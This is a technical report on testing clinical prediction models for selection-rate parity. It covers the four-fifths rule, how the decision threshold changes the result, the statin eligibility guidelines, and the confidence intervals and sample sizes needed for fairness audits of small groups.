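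Agencies have nevertheless started to act on it. The US Office of Personnel Management, which sets the rules for federal hiring, removed its references to the Guidelines in July 2026. By October the EEOC had sent a plan to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's published timetable scheduled the final rule for November 2026, with an effective date of January 2027, although the National Law Review noted that no final rule had yet appeared. According to the EEOC, the rescission would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines. The four-fifths rule could therefore lose the support of the agency most associated with it but remain in use elsewhere in the government and in fairness software.

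### European law

EU law also separates intent from effect. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, which covers health care, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of a racial or ethnic origin at a "particular disadvantage". The practice is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. The corresponding directive on age and disability covers only employment, though many member states' own laws go further.

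Neither the directive nor the EU's Court of Justice sets a fixed numerical threshold for a particular disadvantage. In 1999 the Court ruled on a British unfair dismissal case in which 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a requirement of two years' employment. It thought these figures did not, on the face of it, show that a considerably smaller share of women could meet the requirement. The women's rate was 0.89 times the men's, which would also pass the four-fifths rule. The Court added that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period, which a ratio from a single point in time cannot show.

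Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell concluded in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that European courts' judgments about disparities depend too much on context for any automatic test to replace them. They proposed that courts start from a standard statistic that compares groups after allowing for a legitimate factor. Matos and colleagues likewise think conditional selection-rate parity, which makes the same kind of allowance, fits EU law better than plain parity does. Russell is an author of both papers, so their agreement is not fully independent.

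### What researchers have to report

Medical journals rely on reporting guidelines, which list what a paper should contain. TRIPOD+AI, the guideline for prediction models, is a 27-item checklist that Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024 to update the 2015 version. Authors who follow it describe known health inequalities between sociodemographic groups and state whether they assessed the outcome in the same way in each group. They also explain any steps they took to make the model fair and why they took them, report the model's performance in key subgroups with confidence intervals, and discuss fairness when they interpret the results.

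The TRIPOD+AI checklist prescribes no fairness metric. A paper can satisfy it without reporting any group's selection rate, because selection rate is not usually considered a measure of performance. Matos and colleagues, who include Collins, write that TRIPOD+AI and two similar guidelines treat fairness "with caution and minimal specificity". They attribute this to researchers' poor understanding of fairness metrics, which their literature review aims to improve.

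### Sixty-three metrics and three conditions

The researchers searched five databases for work published between January 2014 and October 2024 and screened 820 records. Nineteen papers qualified, and the researchers found another 23 through reference lists, for a total of 42. Twenty of these came from AI research, 14 from biomedicine and eight from applied ethics. The researchers left "bias", "parity" and "disparity" out of their search terms because they considered those words too ambiguous, so they may have missed some studies of selection-rate parity.

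The 42 papers contained 63 fairness metrics, only 19 of them designed for health care. Forty-eight compare a model's performance across groups and need to know which patients had the outcome. The other 15, including selection-rate parity, do not use outcomes. (Some headings in the review's table of recommendations list error-rate measures as independent of performance, but the text counts them among the 48.)

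Matos and colleagues base the choice between the two kinds of metric on whether the recorded outcomes are an acceptable reference. A biopsy result usually is, but health-care spending may not be if one group has had less access to care. In that case, a metric that ignores outcomes is more appropriate. They also appraise each metric and sort their advice into three levels: recommended under certain conditions, use with caution, and inadvisable. The table shows their advice on some of the measures in this report.

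| Measure | Advice | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate parity | Use with caution | Selection rate is relevant, risk does not differ between groups, threshold is appropriate |
| Conditional selection-rate parity | Recommended | The legitimate factor and the protected trait are not expected to interact |
| Error-rate balance, as a single measure | Inadvisable | Unclear how to combine the two error rates |
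| Calibration compared by group | Use with caution | Needs a calibration plot for each group and a measure of how well the model ranks patients |
| Net benefit by group | Recommended | There is a clear clinical reason for it |

The model for the 10,000 patients meets two of the three conditions for selection-rate parity. The selection rate is relevant because selection determines who gets a scan, and we can assume the 10% threshold is appropriate. The model doesn't meet the third condition, equal risk, because it is well calibrated and its predictions imply that about 7% of A's patients and 13% of B's have the disease. By this guidance, the selection-rate ratio of 0.43 is a poor test of whether the model is fair.

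The condition that two groups have the same risk is hard to check in the cases where Matos and colleagues most favour a metric that ignores outcomes. A hospital that distrusts its recorded outcomes cannot use them to show that the risks are equal. It would need other evidence, such as a population survey or a laboratory measurement that does not depend on access to care.

Matos and colleagues also give an example of the test in use. Ravindranath and colleagues used the records of nearly 40,000 patients in seven US health systems to build models predicting which glaucoma patients would need surgery within 12 months. For sex, the parity value was 0.134 for the model that left out the sensitive trait and 0.038 for the one that included it (lower is fairer). Matos and colleagues do not name a value at which either model would pass. They warn that a numerical gap need not be clinically meaningful,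 and suggest setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group instead of pursuing "statistical parity at all costs".

### How often researchers use the test

Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed 35 studies that tried to reduce bias in health-care algorithms. Nine of them (26%) compared selection rates, under the names statistical parity, demographic parity or disparate impact. Sixteen (46%) compared some form of accuracy and eight (23%) compared calibration. Elsewhere the paper gives 11 as the number of studies using parity measures, probably because its table lists two of the nine under two names.

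The nine studies are a minority, and the test is probably even less common in medicine as a whole, because every study in the review set out to correct a bias, mostly racial or ethnic. The search stopped in November 2022, so the count may not reflect current practice. None of the 35 studies had tested its method in routine care.

Thirty of the 35 studies reported that their method worked, but they judged this by their own criteria. Gadhoumi and colleagues found no common threshold for how much a gap had to shrink, and no study that had asked patients, clinicians or anyone else affected how large a reduction would matter.

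## How the decision threshold changes the result

A risk model has no selection rate until someone chooses a threshold. In the 10,000-patient example, the selection rates of 15% and 35% apply only at the 10% threshold. A different threshold would give different rates for the same model and patients.

| Threshold | A flagged | B flagged | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 1 |
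| 5% | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 0.67 |
| 10% | 15% | 35% | 20 points | 0.43 |
| 30% | 5% | 15% | 10 points | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0 points | Undefined |

The difference in selection rates between groups is zero at thresholds of 1% and 50%, because the model flags everyone at 1% and nobody at 50%. Between those thresholds, the difference and the ratio of the selection rates can change in different ways. Raising the threshold from 5% to 10% leaves the difference at 20 points but lowers the ratio from 0.67 to 0.43. Raising it from 10% to 30% halves the difference but makes the ratio worse.

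The ratio falls because B's share of patients rises with risk. B makes up 14% of the patients with a 2% risk, 20% of those at 8%, 33% of those at 20% and 43% of those at 40%. A higher threshold leaves only the risk levels where B's share is largest.

Group B has the higher rate at every threshold between 2% and 40%, but in other data the groups can swap places, or be equal at one threshold and far apart at the next. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, give an example with four people. The model assigns risks of 35% and 55% to the two people in one group, and 45% and 65% to the two in the other. At a threshold of 50%, it flags one person in each group, which is perfect parity. At 60% it flags nobody in the first group and half of the second. (The paper prints this gap as 0.67, but it is 0.5.)

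### Thresholds that weigh harm against benefit

One way to choose a threshold is to compare what a patient stands to gain and lose. A scan benefits a patient who has the disease and harms, at least slightly, a patient who does not. For a patient with risk p, the average gain is p × benefit − (1 − p) × harm. This is zero or more when

p ≥ harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

so the right-hand side is the threshold. If finding a case does nine times as much good as an unnecessary scan does harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. UTICalc's 2% threshold for a catheter implies a benefit 49 times the harm.

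When the decision threshold is the risk above which the action is expected to do more good than harm, a group's selection rate is the share of its members who can expect to gain. This assumes that the predictions are accurate and that the action does as much good and harm in one group as in the other. Under these assumptions, a gap in selection rates means that a larger share of one group can expect to gain. If the benefits or harms differ between groups, there is a case for group-specific thresholds.

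Moving the threshold to close the gap in selection rates would change the value placed on a missed case. In the example, the ratio of selection rates reaches 0.8 only at a threshold of 2% or lower, where the hospital would scan all 10,000 patients.

Guideline committees often set one threshold for a whole country by weighing the benefits of treatment against its harms. Hospitals that follow the guideline then use the same threshold, which makes their selection rates easier to compare. But the threshold represents the same actual risk in every group only if the model's predictions are accurate in each one.

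### Thresholds chosen for statistical convenience

Many researchers use a 50% threshold because it is the default in their software. By the formula above, 50% is the right threshold only if the harm of an unnecessary action equals the benefit of a necessary one, which is seldom true in medicine.

Some studies choose the threshold that maximises Youden's index, which is sensitivity minus the false positive rate. *Explainable machine learning for early detection of Escherichia coli urinary tract infections* reports results for both this threshold and the default of 50% in 93 test patients. The published figures imply that the model flagged 45 patients at the default and 49 at the Youden threshold of 47.6%. This small change raises the selection rate from 48% to 53%.

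The threshold that maximizes Youden's index also depends on who is in the data. Flagging one more patient with risk p raises sensitivity by p ÷ (number of cases), on average, and raises the false positive rate by (1 − p) ÷ (number of non-cases). The first increase is larger whenever p is above the prevalence, so the best threshold by this index for a well-calibrated model is the prevalence, regardless of the disease or treatment.

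Published Youden thresholds, which maximize the sum of sensitivity and specificity, tend to be roughly equal to the proportion of patients who have the outcome. In *Development and validation of a predictive model for severe radiation-induced esophagitis*, a study of inflammation of the gullet after radiotherapy, 17 of 105 patients (16%) had the outcome and the Youden threshold was 13%. That threshold flagged 54 of the 105 patients (51%).

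The 10,000 patients have a prevalence of 8.3%, so a threshold set by Youden's index would flag those at 20% and 40% risk, giving the same selection rates as before, 15% and 35%. If the hospital instead had 9,000 patients from A and 1,000 from B, the prevalence would be 7.8%. The threshold would then also flag the patients at 8% risk, and the rates would rise to 40% and 60%. The ratio would rise from 0.43 to 0.67, even though the model, the disease and the risks within each group stayed the same. A selection-rate gap at such a threshold is hard to interpret, because nobody decided that the threshold was right for the patients.

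### Thresholds set by capacity

Suppose the hospital can do only 1,000 scans and scans the patients with the highest risk first. The 700 patients with a 40% risk all get scans, which leaves 300 for the 1,200 patients with a 20% risk. If the hospital draws lots among those 1,200, about 200 of the scans will go to A and 100 to B. A then gets 600 scans (7.5% of the group) and B gets 400 (20%), a ratio of 0.38. The other 900 patients with a 20% risk, 600 in A and 300 in B, are not scanned, though doctors would have scanned them at a 10% threshold.

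The limit ties the two selection rates together:

8,000 × A's rate + 2,000 × B's rate = 1,000

When the number of scans is fixed, each extra scan for group B must come from group A. Raising B's selection rate by one percentage point takes 20 scans from A and lowers A's rate by a quarter of a point. Under a fixed threshold, flagging one patient doesn't affect whether any other patient is flagged, so B's rate can rise without lowering A's.

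One group's rate can also fall because the other group has grown. If B had 4,000 patients instead of 2,000, with the same mix of risks, exactly 1,000 patients would have a 40% risk and would receive all the scans. A's rate would drop from 7.5% to 5%, even though A's patients had not changed. At a fixed threshold of 10%, the rates would still be 15% and 35%.

The effect of prediction errors also depends on how the threshold is set. If a model overestimates risk in group B, a fixed threshold sends some of B's patients for unnecessary scans. If a capacity limit restricts scans to the highest-ranked patients, the same error also causes some of A's patients to miss scans they needed. Doubling every patient's predicted risk would not change who is scanned under a capacity limit, because the ranking would stay the same. A capacity limit therefore requires scores to be comparable between groups,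 so that patients in A and B with the same score have the same actual risk.

Some programmes set the threshold as a percentile of the risk score. One American care programme, for example, selected patients above the 97th percentile. This fixes the overall selection rate at about 3%, so a parity test can only show how the groups divide a fixed number of places.

### The gap over all thresholds

Although the gap varies with the threshold, its average over all thresholds follows a simple rule. Take one patient with a predicted risk of 20%. The model flags this patient at every threshold from 0% to 20% and at none above, which is 20% of all possible thresholds. The share of thresholds at which the model flags a patient is therefore the same as the patient's predicted risk. Averaging over a whole group gives

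average selection rate over all thresholds = mean predicted risk

and subtracting one group from the other gives

average selection-rate gap over all thresholds = gap in mean predicted risk

In the example, the gap in selection rates is 20 points for thresholds between 2% and 20%, 10 points between 20% and 40%, and zero elsewhere. Multiplying each gap by the width of its range gives 18 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.10 = 5.6 percentage points. This equals the difference in mean predicted risk, which is 7.2% in A and 12.8% in B.

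In a well-calibrated model, each group's mean predicted risk equals its disease prevalence. The gap in selection rates between two groups, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, therefore equals their difference in prevalence. If a disease is more common in one group, a well-calibrated model cannot have equal selection rates at every threshold. If the rates are equal over some range of thresholds, the gap must be larger than the difference in prevalence at others.

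Two groups can have the same mean score but different selection rates, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel across thresholds. In an example from Han and colleagues, one group has four people with a score of 0.4 and one with 0.9, and everyone in the other group has 0.5. Both means are 0.5. At any threshold between 0.4 and 0.5, the model flags 20% of the first group and 100% of the second. Between 0.5 and 0.9, it flags 20% of the first group and nobody in the second. The gaps cancel because the first is 80 points over a width of 0.1 and the second is 20 points in the other direction over a width of 0.4.

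### Measures that compare whole score distributions

Researchers can keep gaps in opposite directions from cancelling by averaging their sizes. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) proves that this average equals the Wasserstein-1 distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The distance is the average amount by which one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. It is also the share of decisions that this move would change if the threshold were picked at random between 0 and 1. For groups A and B, all three quantities are 5.6%. A distance of zero means that the groups have equal selection rates at every threshold, which Jiang and colleagues call strong demographic parity.

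Han and colleagues propose the same distance as ABCC, the area between the two groups' cumulative curves. They also propose ABPC, which compares the share of each group that has each score and ranges from 0 to 2. In the example, the differences at the four risk levels (20, 0, 10 and 10 points) add up to 40 points, or 0.40. Unlike ABCC, ABPC ignores how far apart the scores are. *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) also lists the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap at any threshold, which is 20 points here.

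Han and colleagues found that whether a fairness correction appears to work can depend on the measure used. They trained a model to predict income and penalised it for differences in mean score between men and women. The difference in means fell from 25.9 points to 1.3, but the selection-rate difference fell only from 21.8 points to 15.6, and the area between the two groups' score density curves (ABPC) fell only from 0.99 to 0.81.

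Researchers continue to adopt measures that compare whole score distributions. *RECAST* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance to look for disparities that persist at all thresholds, and *Sublinear Algorithms for Wasserstein and Total Variation Distances* (2025) estimates that distance for fairness audits by sorting scores into buckets. In medicine, single thresholds are still common. Matos and colleagues collected 63 metrics, 33 of which need a threshold, and they criticise the field for relying too much on such metrics. They are also wary of comparing mean scores, partly because the usual measure has no uncertainty estimate.

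Han and colleagues argue for covering all thresholds because the threshold may change after developers have tested the model. For example, a doctor may lower it for a patient with a family history of the disease. This is a good reason to test several thresholds, but not to weight them all equally. No hospital would wait for a 70% risk before ordering a scan. In the example, the model flags nobody at thresholds from 40% to 100%, which make up more than half of the range and pull the average gap down to 5.6 points. Over thresholds from 5% to 30%, which doctors might use, the average gap is 16 points. A plot of each group's selection rate across that range is more useful than any single number.

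### Statin eligibility under a fixed threshold

The best-documented example of these effects is the American guidance on statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. From 2013, doctors used the pooled cohort equations to estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. They considered a statin if the risk was 7.5% or more, and a stronger dose if it was 20% or more. There were separate equations for Black women, white women, Black men and white men.

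A fixed threshold does not guarantee that doctors treat every group at the same actual risk. In 2022, researchers refitted the equations to data from 25,619 people in six cohort studies and compared several versions at the two guideline thresholds. One version included a penalty for unequal error rates between the four groups. Overall, patients with a predicted risk of 7.5% under this version had an actual risk of about 4%, and those with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of about 44%. Doctors using it to follow the guideline would have started treating some patients much too early and intensified treatment for others much too late. The researchers recommended checking calibration at the thresholds separately for each group.

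The same kind of error can produce parity. Suppose the model in the 10,000-patient example predicted a 9% risk for the 400 patients in B whose actual risk is 20%. B's selection rate at the 10% threshold would fall from 35% to 15%, the same as A's, and the model would pass the test because it underestimated those patients' risk.

The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, published in 2023, leave out race, add kidney function, and generally predict much lower risks. *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used a national survey of 7,765 adults to estimate what would happen if doctors adopted PREVENT but kept the 7.5% threshold. The table gives the share of each group that was taking a statin or would get a recommendation for one.

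| Group | Pooled cohort equations | PREVENT |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 37.1% | 32.5% |
| Men | 50.7% | 39.8% |
| Black adults | 49.1% | 39.2% |
| White adults | 44.9% | 36.9% |

The selection rates move closer together. The ratio of women's rate to men's rises from 0.73 to 0.82, enough to pass the four-fifths rule, and the ratio of white to Black adults' rates rises from 0.91 to 0.94. But the gaps narrow because every group loses eligibility and the groups with higher rates lose more. In total, 14.3 million fewer people would qualify. Diao and colleagues project that this change, together with the smaller change in eligibility for blood pressure drugs, would lead to 107,000 additional heart attacks and strokes over ten years.

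The smaller racial gap may partly reflect errors in prediction. Diao and colleagues cite validation data in which PREVENT underestimated risk more for Black adults (calibration slope 1.26, where 1 is perfect) than for white adults (1.06).

The rates in the table also depend less on the threshold than they seem to, because about 62.5 million people would qualify at any threshold. They already take statins or have another reason to, such as diabetes. Under PREVENT, only about 5 million of the 67.5 million people who qualify do so because of their predicted risk.

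Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup*, studied only patients whose eligibility depended on predicted risk. They applied both sets of equations to 36,430 primary care patients in Nashville who were not taking statins. At the 7.5% threshold, PREVENT cut the number eligible by 78%. Some cardiologists had suggested lowering the threshold to between 3% and 5% to offset this drop, so the researchers also tested 3%.

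| Change in number eligible, compared with the old equations at 7.5% | PREVENT at 7.5% | PREVENT at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | −78.2% | +27.5% |
| Women | −82.6% | +53.7% |
| Black patients | −81.2% | −4.7% |

These figures are changes in the number of eligible patients in each group, not selection rates, but we can use them to calculate how the ratios between rates changed because group sizes stayed the same. With the same equations, women's selection rate relative to that of all patients fell by about 20% at the 7.5% threshold and rose by about 21% at the 3% threshold. Black patients' relative rate fell by about 14% at the 7.5% threshold and 25% at the 3% threshold. Eligibility among white patients rose by 32.7% at the 3% threshold.

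Wright and colleagues explain that the effect on a group depends on how many of its patients have risks near the threshold. Mean predicted risk fell most in patients aged 70 to 75, from 18.8% to 8.1%, but many of them started so high that they stayed above the 7.5% threshold. Among patients in their forties, it fell only from 2.1% to 1.2%, but 98% of those who had been eligible lost their eligibility.

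Results for women at the 7.5% threshold differ between the two studies. In the national survey, among people whose eligibility depended only on predicted risk, the number eligible fell by about 67% for women and 77% for men. In Nashville, eligibility fell more than average among women. The Nashville patients were all seen at one medical centre, and the researchers there used fuller versions of PREVENT that include neighbourhood deprivation, so either the patients or the equations could explain the difference.

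### The 2026 guideline

In March 2026 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association adopted PREVENT and changed the thresholds for statins. Doctors now recommend statins to people with a ten-year risk of about 5% or more. They can also offer them to people aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is low but whose 30-year risk is high.

*Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) applied both guidelines in full to 2,747 adults in the national survey. Eligibility rose from 39.8% under the old guideline to 54.3% under the new one. The following selection rates are derived from the paper's breakdown of who gained and lost eligibility.

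| Group | 2018 guideline | 2026 guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 32% | 48% |
| Men | 48% | 61% |
| Black adults | 47% | 58% |
| White adults | 39% | 55% |

The rates again move closer together, but this time they rise in every group. The ratio of women's rate to men's rises from 0.67 to 0.78, and that of white to Black adults' rates from 0.83 to 0.95. Without the 30-year risk rule, 66% fewer people would have become newly eligible. These estimates are rough, particularly for Black adults, who made up about a tenth of the population.

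In *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations*, Murphy, Hershey and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the new equations and ten-year thresholds in 6,098 people whom an earlier study had followed for about ten years. The share with a statin recommendation fell only slightly, from 55.2% to 50.4%. The actual number of heart attacks and strokes had been only 50% to 64% of what the old equations predicted, depending on the risk category, so an old predicted risk of 7.5% corresponded to a real risk of roughly 4% to 5%. Although the threshold fell by a third, the real risk it corresponded to hardly changed.

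It is less certain that patients with a PREVENT score of 5% really have a 5% risk. PREVENT was fairly well calibrated in Murphy and colleagues' study, where only 16% of participants took statins at the start. But *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, a large American cohort study, found that PREVENT underestimated risk in patients who were not on statins, the group for whom doctors use the threshold, and that the old equations came closer. Wright and colleagues note that eligible Black patients are less likely than eligible white patients to take statins. If the underestimate is real, it could therefore affect a larger share of Black patients and make their selection rate too low, even with the same threshold for everyone.

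## Small groups and statistical uncertainty

A selection rate also depends on chance. The patients a clinic scored last year are a sample of those who might have come, and the smaller a group is, the more its rate depends on which patients happened to come.

Suppose a small clinic flagged 9 of 60 patients in one group (15%) and 120 of 600 in another (20%). The ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. Flagging one more patient in the small group, whose predicted risk may have been a tenth of a percentage point below the threshold, would raise that group's rate to 16.7% and the ratio to 0.83, which passes.

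Suppose the model's true selection rate is 20% in both groups. In a group of 60, it would still flag nine or fewer patients about 21% of the time, which puts the ratio below 0.8. It would flag 16 or more about 13% of the time, which puts the ratio above 1.25. A clinic that applied both limits would get a false alarm about one time in three. The test can also easily miss a real difference. If the small group's true rate were 15%, the model would still flag ten or more patients, enough to meet the 0.8 limit, about 41% of the time.

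### Intervals for a difference and a ratio

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. For two groups with selection rates p₁ and p₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, the interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

For the clinic this gives −5 points, plus or minus 9.6, so the true difference could be anywhere from −14.6 to +4.6 points.

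For the ratio, statisticians calculate the interval on a logarithmic scale and convert it back. If x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of flagged patients,

s = √(1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₂ − 1/n₂)

and the limits are the ratio divided by e^(1.96s) and the ratio multiplied by e^(1.96s). The clinic's s is 0.32, which gives an interval of about 0.40 to 1.40. The small group's true rate could be less than half the other group's, or 40% higher.

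Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small group, which has only nine flagged patients. If the larger group had 600,000 patients instead of 600, with the same 20% rate, the interval for the ratio would shrink only to 0.41 to 1.37. In the 10,000-patient example, both groups are large and chance doesn't explain the gap. The interval there is 17.8 to 22.2 points for the 20-point difference and 0.40 to 0.46 for the ratio of 0.43.

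To conclude that two groups have similar selection rates, a hospital would need the whole confidence interval for the ratio of those rates to lie inside its tolerance. An interval that includes 1 is not enough, because it may also include 0.5. At a 20% selection rate, fitting the interval between 0.8 and 1.25 requires about 620 patients in each group, even if the observed ratio is exactly 1.

Intervals also show which verdicts could easily change. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) ran the same models on the same records, including hospital readmissions, and changed only the numerical precision or the software that ran the models. Among their first set of models, 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval contained the pass mark changed under at least one setup, while none of the other 43 did.

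### The bootstrap, and where it fails

Many fairness tools, including the R package fairmetrics, use the bootstrap instead of a formula to calculate the confidence interval. The software draws a new sample of patients at random from the original ones, allowing the same patient to appear more than once, and recalculates the ratio. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the intensive care model that flagged women 2.12 times as often as men, Smith and colleagues report an interval of 1.49 to 3.04, so the whole interval is above a tolerance of 0.8 to 1.25.

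Both the bootstrap and the formulas are unreliable in very small groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that predicts high income from census data. One group contained two people, and the model evidently selected neither. The formula for the difference gave an interval of −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is far too narrow for a group of two, because the term p(1 − p) is zero when the observed rate is 0%. The bootstrap gave the same interval, because samples drawn from two unselected people never contain a selected one.

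Ferrara and colleagues therefore switch to a Bayesian method when any of four counts is below 30: the flagged and unflagged people in the group, and the flagged and unflagged people outside it. The method first treats all possible rates as equally plausible, then updates that assumption with the counts. For the group of two, it gave an interval of −19 to +49 points, too wide to support any conclusion. For a group of 1,522 people, all the methods gave almost identical intervals. The clinic's nine flagged patients are fewer than 30, so it should use the Bayesian method too.

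All these methods treat patients as independent. If a hospital counts admissions or visits and some patients come often, the real uncertainty is larger than the formulas give.

### How many patients an audit needs

To estimate one group's rate p to within a margin m, a hospital needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

patients. For a rate of 20% and a margin of 3 points, that is about 680. To detect a difference between two groups, it needs in each group about

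n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Rates of 16% and 20%, exactly at the four-fifths limit, require about 1,440 patients per group. If one group is so large that its rate is practically certain, about 660 in the smaller group are enough.

The table shows how the uncertainty shrinks as a group grows. It assumes that the true rate is 20% in both groups and that the larger group's rate is known exactly.

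| Patients in the smaller group | Margin of error | Chance of a ratio below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | ±10.1 points | 21% |
| 100 | ±7.8 points | 13% |
| 200 | ±5.5 points | 6% |
| 680 | ±3.0 points | under 1% |
| 1,440 | ±2.1 points | under 0.1% |

Rare actions need far more patients. Detecting 1.6% against 2%, which is also a ratio of 0.8, takes about 17,300 per group.

The smallest group limits how precisely selection rates can be compared, so the total size of a dataset is a poor guide. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) measures the size of an audit by the minimum number of people from each group. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, which presents a method for planning clinical prediction studies, gives an example from a model for acute kidney injury. The usual calculation gives a minimum of 511 participants, but a random sample of that size would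 include only about 40 Black and 13 Asian patients. The full dataset of 20,413 has 508 Asian patients, which is still too few to estimate a 20% rate with a margin of error of 3 percentage points.

A sample that is too small can even reverse the direction of the measured difference. In the experiments in *Access Denied* (2025), the true difference in selection rates was −7 points, but more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500 showed a difference in the other direction.

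*Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) proposes measuring bias by the number of people an auditor needs to detect a gap in error rates, with a smaller number indicating a larger bias. Applied to selection rates, this measure gives about 70 patients per group for the running example's rates of 15% and 35%, and 1,440 for rates of 16% and 20%. The required sample size is useful for planning, but it does not measure how much a gap matters to patients.

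A clinic that sees 60 patients from a group each year would need more than 11 years to reach 680. It could combine its records with those of other hospitals that use the same model and threshold, but differences between their patients would then affect the comparison. Otherwise, it should publish the counts and the interval and call the result inconclusive.

### False alarms from the four-fifths rule

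Researchers noticed the problem soon after US agencies adopted the four-fifths rule for hiring. *Another Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* (1979) gives a way to calculate the exact probabilities of finding adverse impact where there is none and of missing it where it exists.

Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated hiring from groups with no underlying difference in scores, and the results often met the rule's criterion for adverse impact anyway. In pools of 200 applicants, 24 of them from a minority, these false alarms occurred 10% to 35% of the time when hiring was selective. Also requiring a statistically significant difference eliminated many of them.

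US enforcement practice came to include such a requirement. *Employee selection procedures*, guidance from OFCCP, the Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors, tells staff to divide the difference between two selection rates by its standard error when the pool has 30 or more people. Staff treat a result of 2 or more as significant, and the clinic's result is about 0.9. The office generally would not pursue a ratio below 0.8 unless the gap was both statistically and practically significant.

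A significance test reduces false alarms but misses more real gaps. If the clinic's true rates were 15% and 20%, the test would detect the difference less than one time in five. With groups of 60 and 600, the gap must be about 15 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A hospital that reports "no significant difference" for a small group should also report the smallest gap the test could reliably have detected.

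Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that an audit can find no disparity because none exists, because the auditors looked at the wrong features, or because the group was too small, and the output looks the same in each case. They tested this on synthetic records for 16 diseases, comparing error rates across 15 characteristics such as insurance and income. How often a characteristic produced significant results correlated more strongly with the size of its gap relative to the smallest gap the test could detect (rank correlation 0.78) than with the size of the gap alone (0.56).

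### Why the widest gap is too wide

When there are several groups, many tools report the difference between the highest and lowest selection rates. This difference is biased upward because chance raises some groups' rates and lowers others', and choosing the two extremes tends to pick the groups that chance has pushed furthest apart.

If ten groups of 100 patients each have a true selection rate of 20%, the standard error of each observed rate is 4 percentage points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest observed rates is about three times that, or 12 points. Typical extremes would be 14% and 26%, a ratio of about 0.53. A model with the same true selection rate in every group would therefore fail the four-fifths comparison almost every time.

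The bias depends on how finely the hospital divides its patients. If it split the same 1,000 patients into two groups of 500, the expected gap would be only 2 points. A hospital that compared the gap by sex with the gap by language could wrongly conclude that language was the bigger problem, simply because there are more language groups.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that six common summaries of group differences, including the widest gap, all overestimate the true differences. They recommend using the variance of the groups' rates, because its bias has a simple formula:

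corrected variance = observed variance − average sampling variance

A group's sampling variance is p(1 − p)/n, the square of its standard error. In the example it is 16 square points. If the ten observed rates also have a variance of 16, subtracting the sampling variance leaves 0, and chance accounts for all the variation. If each group had 1,000 patients and the observed variance were still 16, the sampling variance would be 1.6. The remaining 14.4 would correspond to a standard deviation of about 3.8 points in the true rates.

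A bootstrap interval for the corrected variance needs a second correction. The original sample already contains chance variation, and resampling adds about as much again, so Lum and colleagues subtract roughly twice the sampling variance. In their simulation of 5,000 people in 100 groups with identical true rates, bootstrap intervals with no correction, or with only the first, never included the true variance of zero, while intervals with both corrections included it more than 99% of the time. When the true rates differed widely, the double-corrected intervals included the true variance 93% to 95% of the time, compared with 10% to 15% for the uncorrected intervals.

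The corrected variance is harder to explain to a hospital board than a gap in percentage points, and it does not identify which group has the unusual rate. A hospital can keep the widest gap as its measure if it compares that gap with what chance would produce. It can do this by shuffling the group labels among its patients many times and counting how often the widest gap is at least as large as the one observed.

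### Many tests and intersecting groups

Testing each group separately creates a similar problem. If a hospital runs ten independent tests at the 5% level and there are no real differences, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the ten tests uses a 0.5% level. This raises the sample needed to detect a difference between 16% and 20% from about 1,440 to about 2,450 per group. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Roy and colleagues use, limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups an audit reports as different.

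The number of groups grows quickly when researchers combine traits, for example to study older Black women instead of women and Black patients separately. Group B in the running example has 2,000 patients. Dividing it by sex, three age bands and four types of insurance produces 24 subgroups with an average of 83 patients each. At B's selection rate of 35%, a subgroup of that size has a margin of error of about 10 points. Subgroups in real data usually vary more in size. In the census dataset that Lum and colleagues used, many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain one person.

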